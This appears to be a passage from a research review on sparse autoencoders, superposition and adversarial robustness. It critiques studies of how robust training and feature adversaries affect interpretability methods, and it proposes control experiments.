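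Gorton and Lewis used autoencoders to estimate superposition in ImageNet networks, comparing a standard network with three trained to be robust to perturbations of length up to 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active features, autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation.

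Robust training could also lower an autoencoder's error without changing superposition, if it concentrates the variance of the activations in fewer directions. In one of the vision models in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, 96% of the variance lay along a single direction, which the autoencoder reproduced almost perfectly. Its error was therefore only 1.3% of the total variance, even though it was 34% of the variance in the remaining directions. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations using their mean and standard deviation, which corrects for differences in scale but not for how the variance is distributed across directions.

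Another way of measuring superposition gave mixed results. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, counted effective features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of all the activation in the autoencoder's codes. Four features with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Robust training increased F when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and reduced it when the task was hard or capacity was tight. A network can therefore become more robust while using more features, which contradicts the simple version of the superposition account.

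The trend also appears in language models, though the change in reconstruction is small. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compared GPT-2 Small after robust and standard training. With robust training, reconstruction error was 2.65% lower, and 26% fewer features were active in a test of grammar.

### More features under attack, or a misreading?

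Gorton and Lewis expected an attack that exploits interference to activate many features at once. They counted the active features in the autoencoders' codes for 100,000 images per condition:

| Part of the network | Clean images | One-step attack | Projected gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 42 | 42 |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
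| Stage 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The jump from 126 to 351 at the last stage fits their prediction. But the autoencoder learned its directions from clean images, so it may simply describe unfamiliar activations poorly.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an autoencoder has 4,096 features for a 512-dimensional layer, and a feature switches on when the activations' projection onto its direction exceeds 0.1. If we ignore the photograph's own activations, a random displacement of length 1 would switch on about 50 features, and one of length 1.5 would switch on about 270, more than the increase that Gorton and Lewis observed. None of these features would be evidence of how the attack works. The paper reports neither a control with random displacements of the same size nor the reconstruction error on attacked images, and both would be needed to rule this out.

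There is also some doubt about which network the figures describe. Gorton and Lewis call it a ResNet-18, whose four stages have widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, but they report widths of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which match a ResNet-50. Their autoencoders have eight times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so 351 active features would be 8.6% of the total in a ResNet-18 and 2.1% in a ResNet-50. The increase under attack is the same either way, but it is hard to judge how sparse the codes were.

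Stevinson and colleagues ran a partial test of misreading on CLIP by replacing one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the network as usual. They used photographs that CLIP had classified correctly and versions attacked with δ of about 5. With reconstructions at layer 2, 5 or 8, CLIP still labelled 99% of the clean images correctly but only 1–2% of the attacked ones, so the codes for those layers must preserve whatever fools the network. At layer 11, the figures were 86% and 11%, so that autoencoder lost some of what matters in both kinds of image.

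An autoencoder can preserve an attack's effect without preserving the meaning of its features. A "fur" feature that helps to reconstruct an attacked image may represent something that has no label. Evidence on other unfamiliar images is mixed. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that autoencoder features learned from photographs remained useful for classifying sketches and artistic renditions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) instead relies on unfamiliar inputs having unusual codes, and flags an image when its codes differ too much from the average for its predicted class. Sketches still show recognisable objects, so results on them may not predict how an autoencoder responds to faint computed patterns.

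### How stable are the codes?

The closest published experiment to a feature adversary for autoencoders uses text. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) changed or added one token (a word or part of a word) to make a text's code resemble that of an unrelated text. In one of their main experiments, this nearly doubled the overlap between the two texts' most active features. When they tried to move the code away from the original in any direction, only 20–30% of the original's most active features remained.

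The language model's own activations seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them to detect a broad property, such as whether a request was harmful, and the attacks raised the share of missed cases by at most 4.5 percentage points. The attacks therefore changed the autoencoder's code while the model's representation kept at least one important property, whereas a feature adversary changes the representation itself. But the classifiers would have missed other changes, and a new word can change what a text means. Even replacing a word with a synonym reduced the overlap in features by about 30%.

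Some of this instability arises because a feature just above a TopK autoencoder's cutoff disappears from the code if another feature's score rises slightly and displaces it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts for GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active. Those closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those furthest from it only 0.6% of the time. Common features were stable, but on average rare ones stayed active after a paraphrase 64.5% of the time when the autoencoder kept 32 features and 49.7% when it kept 128.

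Keeping more features also improved the reconstruction, so an autoencoder with lower reconstruction error can have less reliable features. Huang and colleagues trained the autoencoder to keep a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text was paraphrased, which raised the survival of rare features by 8.8 percentage points.

Tests on images are milder. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared autoencoder codes for clean and blurred photographs. Fine-tuning the transformer on blurred pictures made it more accurate on them but barely changed the similarity between the codes. Despite the paper's title, the pictures contained ordinary blur and noise rather than computed attacks. Some features may be sensitive because they depend on more than one part of a picture. *Beyond Semantics*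 (2026) scored CLIP's autoencoder features by how much they depend on context, and found a large group with low scores and a distinct group with high scores.

### The altered car under five methods

Sabour and colleagues altered an image of a car so that its FC7 representation closely matched that of Max, a dog. Given only that representation, most interpretation methods would produce a description of a dog. This would be wrong about the picture but could still be accurate about the network, because the later layers receive almost the same numbers from the altered car as they would from Max.

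A nearest-neighbour search would mostly return Max's own neighbours. These are the closest photographs in this layer, but it would be wrong to conclude that the pictures look alike. The list is also only indirect evidence about the network, since Caffenet doesn't search for neighbours when it classifies an image. The neighbours only suggest how the later layers will respond, and they are most reliable when the distances are small.

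Inversion would produce something like a dog, as in Sabour and colleagues' reconstructions. This is a reasonable example of a photograph-like picture that could have this representation, but it is not the picture the network received. Some of its details may come from the method's penalty on unnatural images and play no part in the network's computation.

Feature visualisation searches for an image that strongly activates a chosen feature. It doesn't use the altered car, so a feature adversary can't change the result, but it can change which features someone chooses to visualise. The most active features for the altered car would be roughly the same as Max's, and their visualisations might show fur or a snout. Those visualisations would correctly show patterns that can activate the features, but not what activated them in the altered car.

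Someone who controls the network can corrupt the visualisation. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks so that the search moved from its usual starting noise towards a picture of their choice. A second training goal kept the activations for real photographs nearly the same. The search reproduced the chosen picture almost perfectly in small networks, but in a ResNet-50 it reproduced the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian without the whole composition. The chosen picture reveals very little about what the feature does on photographs. The manipulation works because the search passes through images unlike any photograph, where training had placed few limits on the feature.

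A concept direction is a direction in the layer that researchers associate with a property such as "furry", often by comparing pictures with and without it. The reading for a picture is u·φ(x), where u is the unit vector along that direction, so the readings for the altered car and for Max can differ by at most ‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖. A "furry" direction would therefore give a high reading for the altered car. This reading accurately describes the computation only if later layers use that direction, which researchers can test by removing the component along u and checking whether the output changes. Superposition adds another ambiguity, because a high reading can come from the feature itself or from interference, and a later layer that uses only this direction receives the same input in both cases.

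If the match were exact, a sparse autoencoder applied to FC7 would give the altered car the same code as Max. The code would again list dog features for a picture of a car, though it would describe the computation correctly if the later layers use those features. If the match were close but not exact, the strong dog features should remain active, but those near the cutoff might change. If the two FC7 vectors differ by a distance d and a feature's encoder direction has length 1, the feature's input can change by at most d. The change would typically be only d/64 if the difference pointed in a random direction in FC7's 4,096-dimensional space, but the difference left by a search need not be random.

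No published study appears to have tested a sparse autoencoder on true feature adversaries. A good test would compare the altered car's code with the codes of the original car, the dog, and other photographs whose representations are equally far from the dog's. It would also add random displacements of the same size to the dog's representation, to show how many features change only because the match is imperfect. If some car features remained active in the altered image but not in these controls, they would reveal a trace of the source that a nearest-neighbour search could easily miss. Repeating the test with autoencoders at earlier layers would show at which layer the dog's features replace the car's.
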